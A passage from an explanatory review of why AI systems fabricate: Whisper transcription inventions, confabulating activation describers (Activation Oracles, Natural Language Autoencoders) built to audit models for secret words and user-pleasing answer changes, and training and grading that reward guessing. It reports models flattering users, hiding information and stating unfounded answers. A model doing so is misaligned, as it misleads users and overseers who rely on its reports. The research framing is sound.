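| Best model's setting, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

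The best model also wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-tone clips. Its setting is one of the two exceptions in which leaving out the spoken phrases made the model write unspoken words less often. In the other, the model without those phrases wrote words on 7.1% of the voice-free recordings, but it recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases, and its English error rate rose to 11.3%.

The original model's rate of 99.9% is inflated because Zolkepli had collected many of these recordings after large-v3 wrote words that nobody said in them. The recovery scores may be inflated too, since the training and test phrases came from the same speech synthesis. All the fine-tuned models were less accurate than the original on a test of 58 languages.

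Adding the spoken phrases also lowered the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so the experiment can't show whether the stock phrases mattered or any extra speech would have helped. But having fewer empty transcripts should, if anything, have made the models write more words during silence, and most wrote fewer.

A developer who looked only at the training penalty would have chosen the wrong models. The median penalty was 0.32 without the spoken phrases and 0.62 with them, because an empty transcript is easy to predict.

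### Swiss subtitles that condense and reword

Credits add text to what people say, while ordinary subtitles mostly shorten and reword it. If rewording teaches only style, a recogniser trained on such subtitles should not invent text. Akeret's study is a partial test of this. Akeret fine-tuned large-v3 on up to 1,367 hours of Swiss speech, most of it in dialect and from broadcasts, using professional Standard German subtitles as the targets.

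Training lowered the word error rate on 5,750 test recordings from 28.6% to 25.6%. Akeret used a program to separate real mistakes from differences in style, such as "im Norden von Frankreich" where the reference had "im Norden Frankreichs" (both mean "in the north of France"). Transcripts with real mistakes accounted for 13.8 percentage points of the error rate, and most of the rest came from transcripts that had the right meaning in different words. After checking 60 transcripts by hand, Akeret estimated that the real mistakes themselves amounted to 8.5 points.

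Akeret's early models produced invented phrases and got stuck in loops. They were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. A scaling factor sets how strongly the addition counts. When Akeret reduced this factor from 2 to 0.2, the invented phrases disappeared, even though the targets were still subtitles. A model fine-tuned on subtitles without LoRA didn't produce them either.

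These results fit the claim that added content causes invention and rewording mostly does not. They count against the broader claim that any loosely matched target causes it. Akeret's data also contained some added content, in the form of stray credits and sound descriptions in the subtitles of 14 television series. Training on those series raised the error rate by 2.9 points on a sample of 200 recordings, while training on dialect films with cleaner subtitles lowered it by 2.3. Akeret blames the stray text, but the series and films may have differed in other ways, and the error rate does not count inventions separately.

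Besides the scaling factor, the lack of silence in the training data seems to have mattered, as Zolkepli's argument about filtering would predict. The invented phrases tended to appear during silence at the start of a recording. The test recordings began with an average of 1.92 seconds of silence, but the training clips had a median of only 0.04 seconds, and Akeret had filtered out broadcast clips that were more than half silent. On silent input, the original Whisper gave its "no speech" marker a probability above 90%, while an early fine-tuned model gave it 8.8%. Shortening the silence in the test recordings removed seven of eight such inventions. Zolkepli used a scaling factor of 2 in every LoRA run, but included thousands of silent or voice-free clips in the data, and nearly all of those models invented less than the original.

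Akeret changed several other settings along with the scaling factor, including the number of examples per training step, so the comparison does not isolate the scaling factor's effect. Akeret also did not train a comparison model on word-for-word transcripts of the same audio. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper tuned to transcribe speech word for word, produced no harmful inventions on recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found them, although it got stuck in loops on ten of them. This result is only weak evidence for word-for-word targets, because the test used recordings on which ordinary Whisper had already failed.

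One study of Swiss German therefore can't establish that condensed subtitles are harmless everywhere. Its test recordings all contained speech, so it also doesn't show what the models would write over music. Whisper was already writing subtitle credits over title music before fine-tuning, so a setting that Akeret chose for fine-tuning cannot explain them.

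## Why do models trained to describe another model's internal states make up details?

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Activations can carry information that never appears in the model's output, such as signs that the model has recognised a safety test, so researchers have started to train language models to describe activations in words. These descriptions often get the general topic right but the details wrong, and they are much harder to check than a transcript, which anyone can compare with the recording.

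### What an Activation Oracle learns from

An Activation Oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a question along with some placeholder tokens, and add the activations to its internal numbers at those tokens. They then fine-tune it on about a million examples of three tasks:

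- Given the activations for 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens, write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.
- Answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Answer a question about the instructions that the studied model received, such as to talk like a pirate.

The first task often requires information that the activations don't contain. If a web page says "She was born in", the activation for "in" may show that a place comes next, but not which place, because the model computed it before reading any further. The target is still the exact words on the page. Log loss then favours a guess from the prior, as with the birth dates in the invented biographies, and no training example teaches the describing model to answer that the activation doesn't contain the information.

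The questions about instructions have a similar flaw. A language model that could read the instructions wrote the answers, but the oracle gets only activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest that many of these answers are hard to retrieve from activations and that training on them may directly reward guessing. In one example answer, the assistant engages the user with paradoxes about quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The quoted words would fit almost any chatbot, so an oracle can learn to write such phrases whatever the activation contains.

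*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports both faults that such targets should produce. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. When researchers asked them to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations, the oracles gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.

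The oracles scored at or near chance on this task and two others, one of which was detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user. But Bauer and colleagues found that low scores on such questions can come partly from a tendency to answer "No". On a similar task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, yet it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct than when "No" was. Given a random pair of answers, only one of them meant to please the user, comparing these probabilities would identify that one 83% of the time.

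### Questions that the activation can answer

Some of the oracles' correct answers also reveal less about the other model's internal states than they seem to. Most of the training consists of predicting nearby text, so an oracle can reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those. Researchers call this text inversion, and it reveals nothing that a person couldn't learn by reading the text.

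Bauer and colleagues wrote new training questions to discourage guessing and text inversion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a passage of the studied model's written reasoning and told it to split the passage in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be plausibly answerable from the activations of the first part, but hard to answer from the first part's text alone.

They also changed the text for the context-prediction task from web pages to the studied model's own reasoning. A model's activations help determine what the model writes next, but not what a web author writes next. The table shows the effect of these changes on a benchmark of 11 tasks, where guessing scores 0.

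| Training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Own reasoning instead of web pages | 0.274 |
| New questions | 0.310 |
| Both, plus activations from five layers and a stronger input signal | 0.435 |

The results fit the idea that a target should be answerable from the input, but they don't isolate the effect of answerability. The new questions also came from a newer model and covered a different subject, the model's reasoning. Claude only judged whether a question could plausibly be answered from the activations, and the team did not verify this for each one.

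At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent details more often, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to it making more specific claims. With the later changes, its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over the whole series of changes. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles often make things up.

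Giving an oracle more activations also helps. When the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Invented details fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations. The information needed to answer may be spread over many tokens, so an oracle that receives only one activation has to guess the rest.

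Another precaution is to ask the same question several times. In a test where a model hides a secret word, the oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Repeating the question would not catch an oracle that gives the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem.

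### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a Natural Language Autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward, so training doesn't require a correct description of each activation.

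The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompt Claude to read a text up to some point and list what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The summaries used as training targets can also include details that the verbalizer's input probably doesn't contain. Claude writes each summary from the whole text up to a given token, while the verbalizer receives only that token's activation. In an example about Korean history, Claude's summary quotes the line "What is their crime?" One activation is unlikely to preserve the exact wording of an earlier line. If many summaries contain quotations, the verbalizer can learn to include one without being able to recover its wording. After training, its claims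 about themes were more often right than its claims about details such as quotations.

The later reward doesn't reliably correct what a model learns from bad starting summaries. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the starting summaries with entirely implausible ones. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Irrelevant statements in the summaries did less damage.

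Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how much the finished autoencoders invent. They used a language model to split each description into claims and check them against the source text. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The check excluded predictions of later text and claims about the model's hidden computation. Some unsupported claims could still reflect associations in the activation, so these figures measure errors about the text rather than about the model.

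The same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models and tracked them during training. Better reconstruction correlated with more invention (0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus), but the measure of invention also counts writing defects such as repetition. Both quantities rose during training, so the correlations alone don't show that one caused the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders, while the writing got worse.

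The starting summaries probably account for more of the made-up details than the later reward does. In Lek and colleagues' experiment, training on the reward raised the share of unsupported claims by at most about 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so roughly two thirds or more of the claims must already have been unsupported when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate summaries.

### Why a false detail can earn a reward

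According to one of the source texts in that study, Jonn Hart is the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as two other names, all wrong. The reconstructor can still use these names as evidence that the text has just revealed a man's full name. If that brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, the verbalizer earns a reward for the false names. The honest wording "a man's real name" might work equally well, but the reward does not favour it.

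When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction worsened most when the deleted claim was true. Deleting a false claim worsened reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. For a passage based on Korean royal records, for instance, a description that names the wrong set of records still conveys the subject. The pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a particular description were false.

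*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures how little a single false claim increases reconstruction error, which is the angle between the original and reconstructed activations, each a list of numbers treated as a direction. Replacing a description with one of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, while a fluent version with one false claim increased it by only 0.06 degrees. A test based on reconstruction scored the true description above versions with one to four false claims in just 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

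The reward can also ignore true information. Suppose a description leaves several activations possible, and let *H* stand for the real one. All activations are scaled to length 1. If the reconstructor answers *u*, also of length 1, its average squared error is

2 − 2 *μ* · *u*

where *μ* is the average of the possible activations. The best answer points in the direction of *μ* and has an error of 2 − 2‖*μ*‖, where ‖*μ*‖ is the length of that average. A description can therefore improve the best possible reward only by changing the average.

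Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point north, south, east and west. They cancel out, so *μ* is zero and the error is 2. The correct description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but those two activations also cancel out, so the error is still 2 and the description isn't rewarded for being informative.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points east and the noise has moved the copy towards the northeast. Without a description, the reconstructor can't determine whether the original pointed north or east, so its best answer lies in between. The description "east or west" rules out north, so the answer moves closer to east. The verbalizer's reward combines the reconstructor's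 errors over many levels of noise.

The table compares the two kinds of training. Accuracy measures how well a language model could answer questions about the source text from the description alone.

| Model described | Unsupported claims, ordinary reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
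| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA kept the share of unsupported claims near or below the level reached in the imitation phase, but it did not remove the inventions already there, and most claims remained unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that their reward still doesn't depend on whether the text supports a claim, so it can favour false claims that are useful too.

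Giving the verbalizer more information may also help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that read activations from several layers and positions and make fewer false claims. They also found that long training can make autoencoders worse at some audits, although every test score improves early on.

### Rewarding the parts that a model can recover

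*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVPO, a method that splits the work between two models. An inverter tries to reconstruct the source text from the text's last activation. A separate model, which sees only the reconstructed text, then answers questions. People can read the reconstructed text to see where a mistake came from.

The inverter first learns to imitate the source text, which may be up to 64 tokens long. Log loss treats all those tokens alike, including the ones that the activation doesn't determine. Zhao and colleagues then have the inverter make eight attempts at each text. They score each attempt on whether it conveys the gist, whether it answers a question about a detail, and how well its names and numbers match the source, and they train the inverter to prefer the best attempt to the worst.

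This training comes closer to rewarding only the details that the activation holds. If none of the eight attempts recovers a detail, that detail can't raise one attempt's score above the others. The score for names and numbers also discourages guessing. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", an attempt with only "Alice" scores 0.5, and adding a wrong "London" lowers the score to 0.4.

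A small inverter reading the activations of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.389 out of 1 for gist and detail after imitation training, 0.472 after one round of preference training, and 0.624 after four. The best describer trained directly on questions scored 0.492. In a separate experiment, imitating only the best attempts barely helped, so comparing them with bad attempts seems to matter. The same language model supplied the rewards and graded the final results for gist and detail, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. The share of highly repetitive outputs also rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

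Preference training didn't make names more accurate. In the separate experiment, the score for names and numbers was 0.232 after imitation and 0.228 after training on all three rewards. It fell to 0.201 when the reward covered only the gist, so including names in the reward mostly prevented a drop in accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also used 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes to test whether describers invent patients' names. Each summary gave the name, age and sex of a fictitious patient.

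| Describer | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained on questions | 1–9% | 87–99% |
| Inverter after imitation | 0% | 6% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% |

Preference training can't explain the inverter's low rate of invention, since the rate was even lower before that training. A more likely reason is that the inverter could leave the name out, while the other describers had to answer "What is the patient's name?" after training on questions that always had an answer. For example, the inverter turned a summary about a Ms. Montgomery into one about "a 45 year old female", while two of the others called her "Ms. Smith". The count of invented names includes initials and placeholders such as "NAME_1", so it overstates how often the describers made up a realistic name.

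### Does the describer answer from its own knowledge?

A model trained to describe another model's internal states is itself a language model with broad knowledge of the world, so its mistakes may have little to do with its training targets. In its 2025 introduction to Activation Oracles, Anthropic warned that the oracles might "confabulate plausible guesses" that reflect their own understanding instead of the studied model's.

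*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that describers draw on what they already know. On questions such as which currency a country has, a describer that received Llama's activations scored 0.64 on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text instead. With Ministral, the copy that read the text did better, at 0.68 against 0.61. Such questions therefore can't show whether the describer reads anything from the activations beyond the input text. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave describers facts that the studied model lacked, and the describers often answered from their own knowledge.

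But the oracle's own knowledge can't account for all its correct answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activations from these models, and the word did not appear in the text. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models.

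An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They tested a model trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, and their verbalizer sometimes named the study. The verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so the name could have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Its answers can still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but they are weaker evidence about a particular activation.

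Both explanations can be true. Training on questions that always have answers teaches a describer to give some name, and its own knowledge can supply one, such as "Ms. Smith". If the describer's knowledge were the whole explanation, changing the training targets or rewards should make little difference to how often it invents details. The experiments with Flow-NLA and the patients' names suggest that such changes make a large difference, although neither experiment changed only the training.

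*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a simple check as standard practice, which is to ask the same question with the activation removed. If the answer stays the same, the describer probably didn't need the activation. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes a stricter test, which takes activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. The oracle can't tell the contexts apart by reconstructing those words or using general knowledge, because both are the same in each context.

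## Does training on facts a model does not know teach it to guess?

A describer trained only on questions with answers will name a patient even when it can't recover the name. Ordinary chatbots may learn the same habit from questions about the world. A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions and answers written by people who don't know which facts the model has already learned.

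### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this mismatch teaches models to make things up. The technology news site The Decoder reported two of his examples. If the training data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars and the model already knows that it is science fiction, the example teaches the model to state what it knows. If the question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has never come across it, the target answer "Solo" is still correct, but the model has no grounds for giving it. The example therefore teaches the model to name a title whether or not it knows one.

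This case resembles the biographies with birth dates, except that the fact is missing from the model's memory rather than from its input. Suppose the model has some internal sign of whether it can recall an answer. If the targets for all the questions it can't answer are specific names and dates, log loss again favours a guess from the prior over "I don't know".

Training can also teach a model to withhold answers it knows, if the people writing its training examples don't know them. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, give the example of a writer who doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden and answers "I don't know", although the model does know. If writers did this for 30% of the questions that a model can answer, a model that samples its answers would learn to decline about 30% of such questions. Leo Gao had earlier described, in *Behavior cloning is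 miscalibrated* (2021), how a model becomes overconfident by imitating people who know more than it does and underconfident by imitating people who know less.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the harm depends on what the model learns from an unknown fact. It may memorise that one answer, which does little harm, or it may learn a general rule of making answers up. Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely, because invented answers would usually score badly.

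Some readers of Goldberg's post were not convinced, and one wanted to see experiments. Some argued that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's internal numbers, it can add the new fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, in which models trained on demonstrations made things up less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Someone else replied that this was true only of the largest model.

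### How researchers sort facts into known and unknown

Researchers first have to establish what the model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the most probable answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

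| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers are right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems mostly accurate, since none of the models fine-tuned on a single category, or on the natural mix, got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. A model may still hold a fact that none of these prompts brings out. Other teams use versions of the method with fewer sampled answers, either a dozen or just one.

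### Learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, varying the proportion of questions whose answers it did not know. None of the test questions appeared in these sets, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. The table shows accuracy for models fine-tuned on a single category.

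| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, stopped early | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last figure means that the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it had reliably got right before, even though every target in the training data was correct. In the mixed datasets, removing the unknown examples prevented most of this damage. The model also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it give wrong answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for.

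Schulman's argument predicts mistakes on questions whose answers the model lacks, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mainly found new mistakes about facts that it had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by teaching a small Qwen model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If a general habit of answering unknown questions caused the damage, both kinds of name should have done about equal harm.

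Training on a million places with name-like labels lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 percentage points, while training on places labeled with codes never lowered it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures of code and name, and 10.3 points for name-like labels.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by the way a network stores facts. It represents each place as a list of numbers, and similar names get similar lists. In their simplified model, learning one new fact changes the scores of the possible answers for an old place by an amount proportional to

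*k*(new) · *k*(old)

where each *k* is a place's list of numbers and the dot product measures their overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, but learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects Milan.

This is good evidence that interference between similar facts causes most of the forgetting, though a habit of guessing might also spread more easily between similar names. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Its accuracy on known facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it still learned nearly all the new ones. These results don't show what a model does when it can't answer a question and has the option of saying so.

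### What models answer when they don't know

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested that more directly with Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the fine-tuned model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. The model had learned the usual answers to unfamiliar questions and guessed blindly from them.

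They also fine-tuned the model on three versions of a trivia dataset. When the target for every question was the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model instead said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third version assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to random questions, and the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. The model's behavior therefore depended on which questions had the "I don't know" target, not just how many. Of the experiments from that period, this one fits Schulman's argument best.

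Training a model to say "I don't know" can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". With the original answers and early stopping, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

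Schulman had also predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers would invent more, because the larger model knows more. Wee and Baghdadi tested this with LLaMA models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the small model on either its own answers or the large model's. The table shows the small model's results on 17,524 new questions, averaged over one to five passes through the data.

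| Source of the training answers | Wrong | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model itself | 704 | 7,043 | 9,777 |
| The larger model | 1,491 | 7,830 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers more than doubled, as Schulman expected. But the small model also gave about 1,570 more answers than before, and half of the additional answers were right. Wee and Baghdadi note that the larger model's data contained fewer "I don't know" targets. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they didn't hold that number constant, so the effect may come from the number of such targets as well as from their mismatch with what the small model knew.

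### Why error-free text still produces false statements

A model can make things up before any fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of telling whether a given statement is true.

Any language model can be tested on how well it separates real statements from errors. Half the test statements come from real, error-free text, and half are errors picked at random from *E* possible ones. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. If it wrongly rejects a share *m* of the real statements and wrongly accepts a share *u* of the errors, its error rate is (*m* + *u*)/2.

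Now let the same model write. It accepts *uE* errors, each with a probability above 1/*E*, so it will produce one of them with a probability of at least *u*. Log loss also tends to make the total probability of the rejected statements match their share of real text, which is *m*. Valid statements can account for only a little of that. If there are *V* of them, those below the cut-off have a total probability of at most *V*/*E*, and the rest of *m* must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives

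error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ (delta) is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is tiny. If the birthday never appeared in training, the model can't distinguish the right date from a wrong one, and the bound is high. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such missing facts are from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the butterflies a collector has caught are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

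A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, because that answer is rare in real text. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that models don't have to make up answers, since they can abstain.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after later training because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

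They propose to tell the model the penalty for mistakes in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 75%, a mistake would cost three points.

Kang and colleagues showed that changing the reward for abstaining can change whether a model guesses. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

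Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, studied how grading affects the choice between methods. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

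The argument about grading lacks evidence that benchmark scores actually led developers to train models to guess. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 work, described it in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, as "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows only which method a test would favour.

Models sometimes give false answers even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models were given a description of one of two similar scientists, along with a fact that ruled out the other. Models from four developers chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, often even when they answered correctly about the decisive facts in isolation. Teaching a model to abstain when it lacks a fact would not prevent such mistakes.

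### Inventions that earn a reward

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce made-up claims, although it was supposed to discourage them. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward often depends only on the final answer. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer the question correctly. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim.

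In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (November 2026), Atmakuru and Goyal measured whether models retain such sentences. They trained six open models on questions about stories and on trivia, and collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and compared how often the model chose it before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions that were not in the training data.

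On trivia, where Atmakuru and Goyal could compare the two, the model retained retracted statements almost as firmly as the others. A retraction at the end of a paragraph evidently doesn't undo the reward for the sentence before it. The effect was also larger on harder questions. They suggest that this is because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and gives more weight to a rare success. Under the usual formula, a correct attempt gets seven times as much weight when one attempt in eight is correct as when seven in eight are.

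The models also became less likely to abstain. When "none of the above" was the correct option, they picked it 7.23 points less often after the false statement was rewarded. Multiple-choice questions may overstate how often a model would produce the false statement without seeing it as an option. However, the probability of writing it in response to the original question also rose sharply after the rewarded step, and Atmakuru and Goyal saw no comparable rise for unrewarded statements. The false statements persisted after a second pass through the training data.

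### How often leading models guess now

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. This rate varies widely among leading models.

These models presumably all went through pretraining, and their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. The spread therefore suggests that pretraining and the usual grading do not alone determine how often a model guesses. It could come from differences in the models' pretraining data, fine-tuning examples, rewards or effort settings. To find out whether unknown facts in fine-tuning make a model guess more often, a developer would have to train two versions of one model that differ only in whether their fine-tuning data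 includes those facts.

A model that knows a great deal can also have a high hallucination rate. In spring 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on the test, 57%, but guessed on nearly nine in ten of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, so more than a third of all its responses were wrong. A model that knew only 20% of the answers and guessed wrongly on half of the rest would have a much lower hallucination rate, 50%, but 40% of its responses would be wrong.

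A model can also get a low rate by declining questions it could have answered. One that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. To find out how many of the declined questions the model could have answered, researchers would need to test it many times on each question before the fine-tuning, as Gekhman and colleagues did to sort their questions.

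## What does a model learn from flawed demonstrations, and does a stronger model copy fewer of the flaws?

Many models learn a task by imitating demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of human drivers. Those drivers sometimes brake late because they are distracted, and nearly all of them drive slightly above the speed limit. They also occasionally brake for a siren that the car's cameras don't record.

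The late braking is an isolated mistake, which the model can average out if most drivers brake in time in similar situations. The speeding is a shared habit, so the model will learn it as part of the task. Braking for a siren is correct, but the model's input doesn't show the reason for it. If drivers brake for a siren in 1% of the moments that look alike on camera, training with log loss pushes the model towards a braking probability of 1% in all of them. A model that samples its actions will then sometimes brake for no reason, and one that always takes the most probable action will never brake for a siren.

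### Chess players whose blunders cancel out

A model can outperform every person it imitates if their mistakes are scattered enough. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, called ChessFormers, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned from the written moves and results, without being given a board or the rules.

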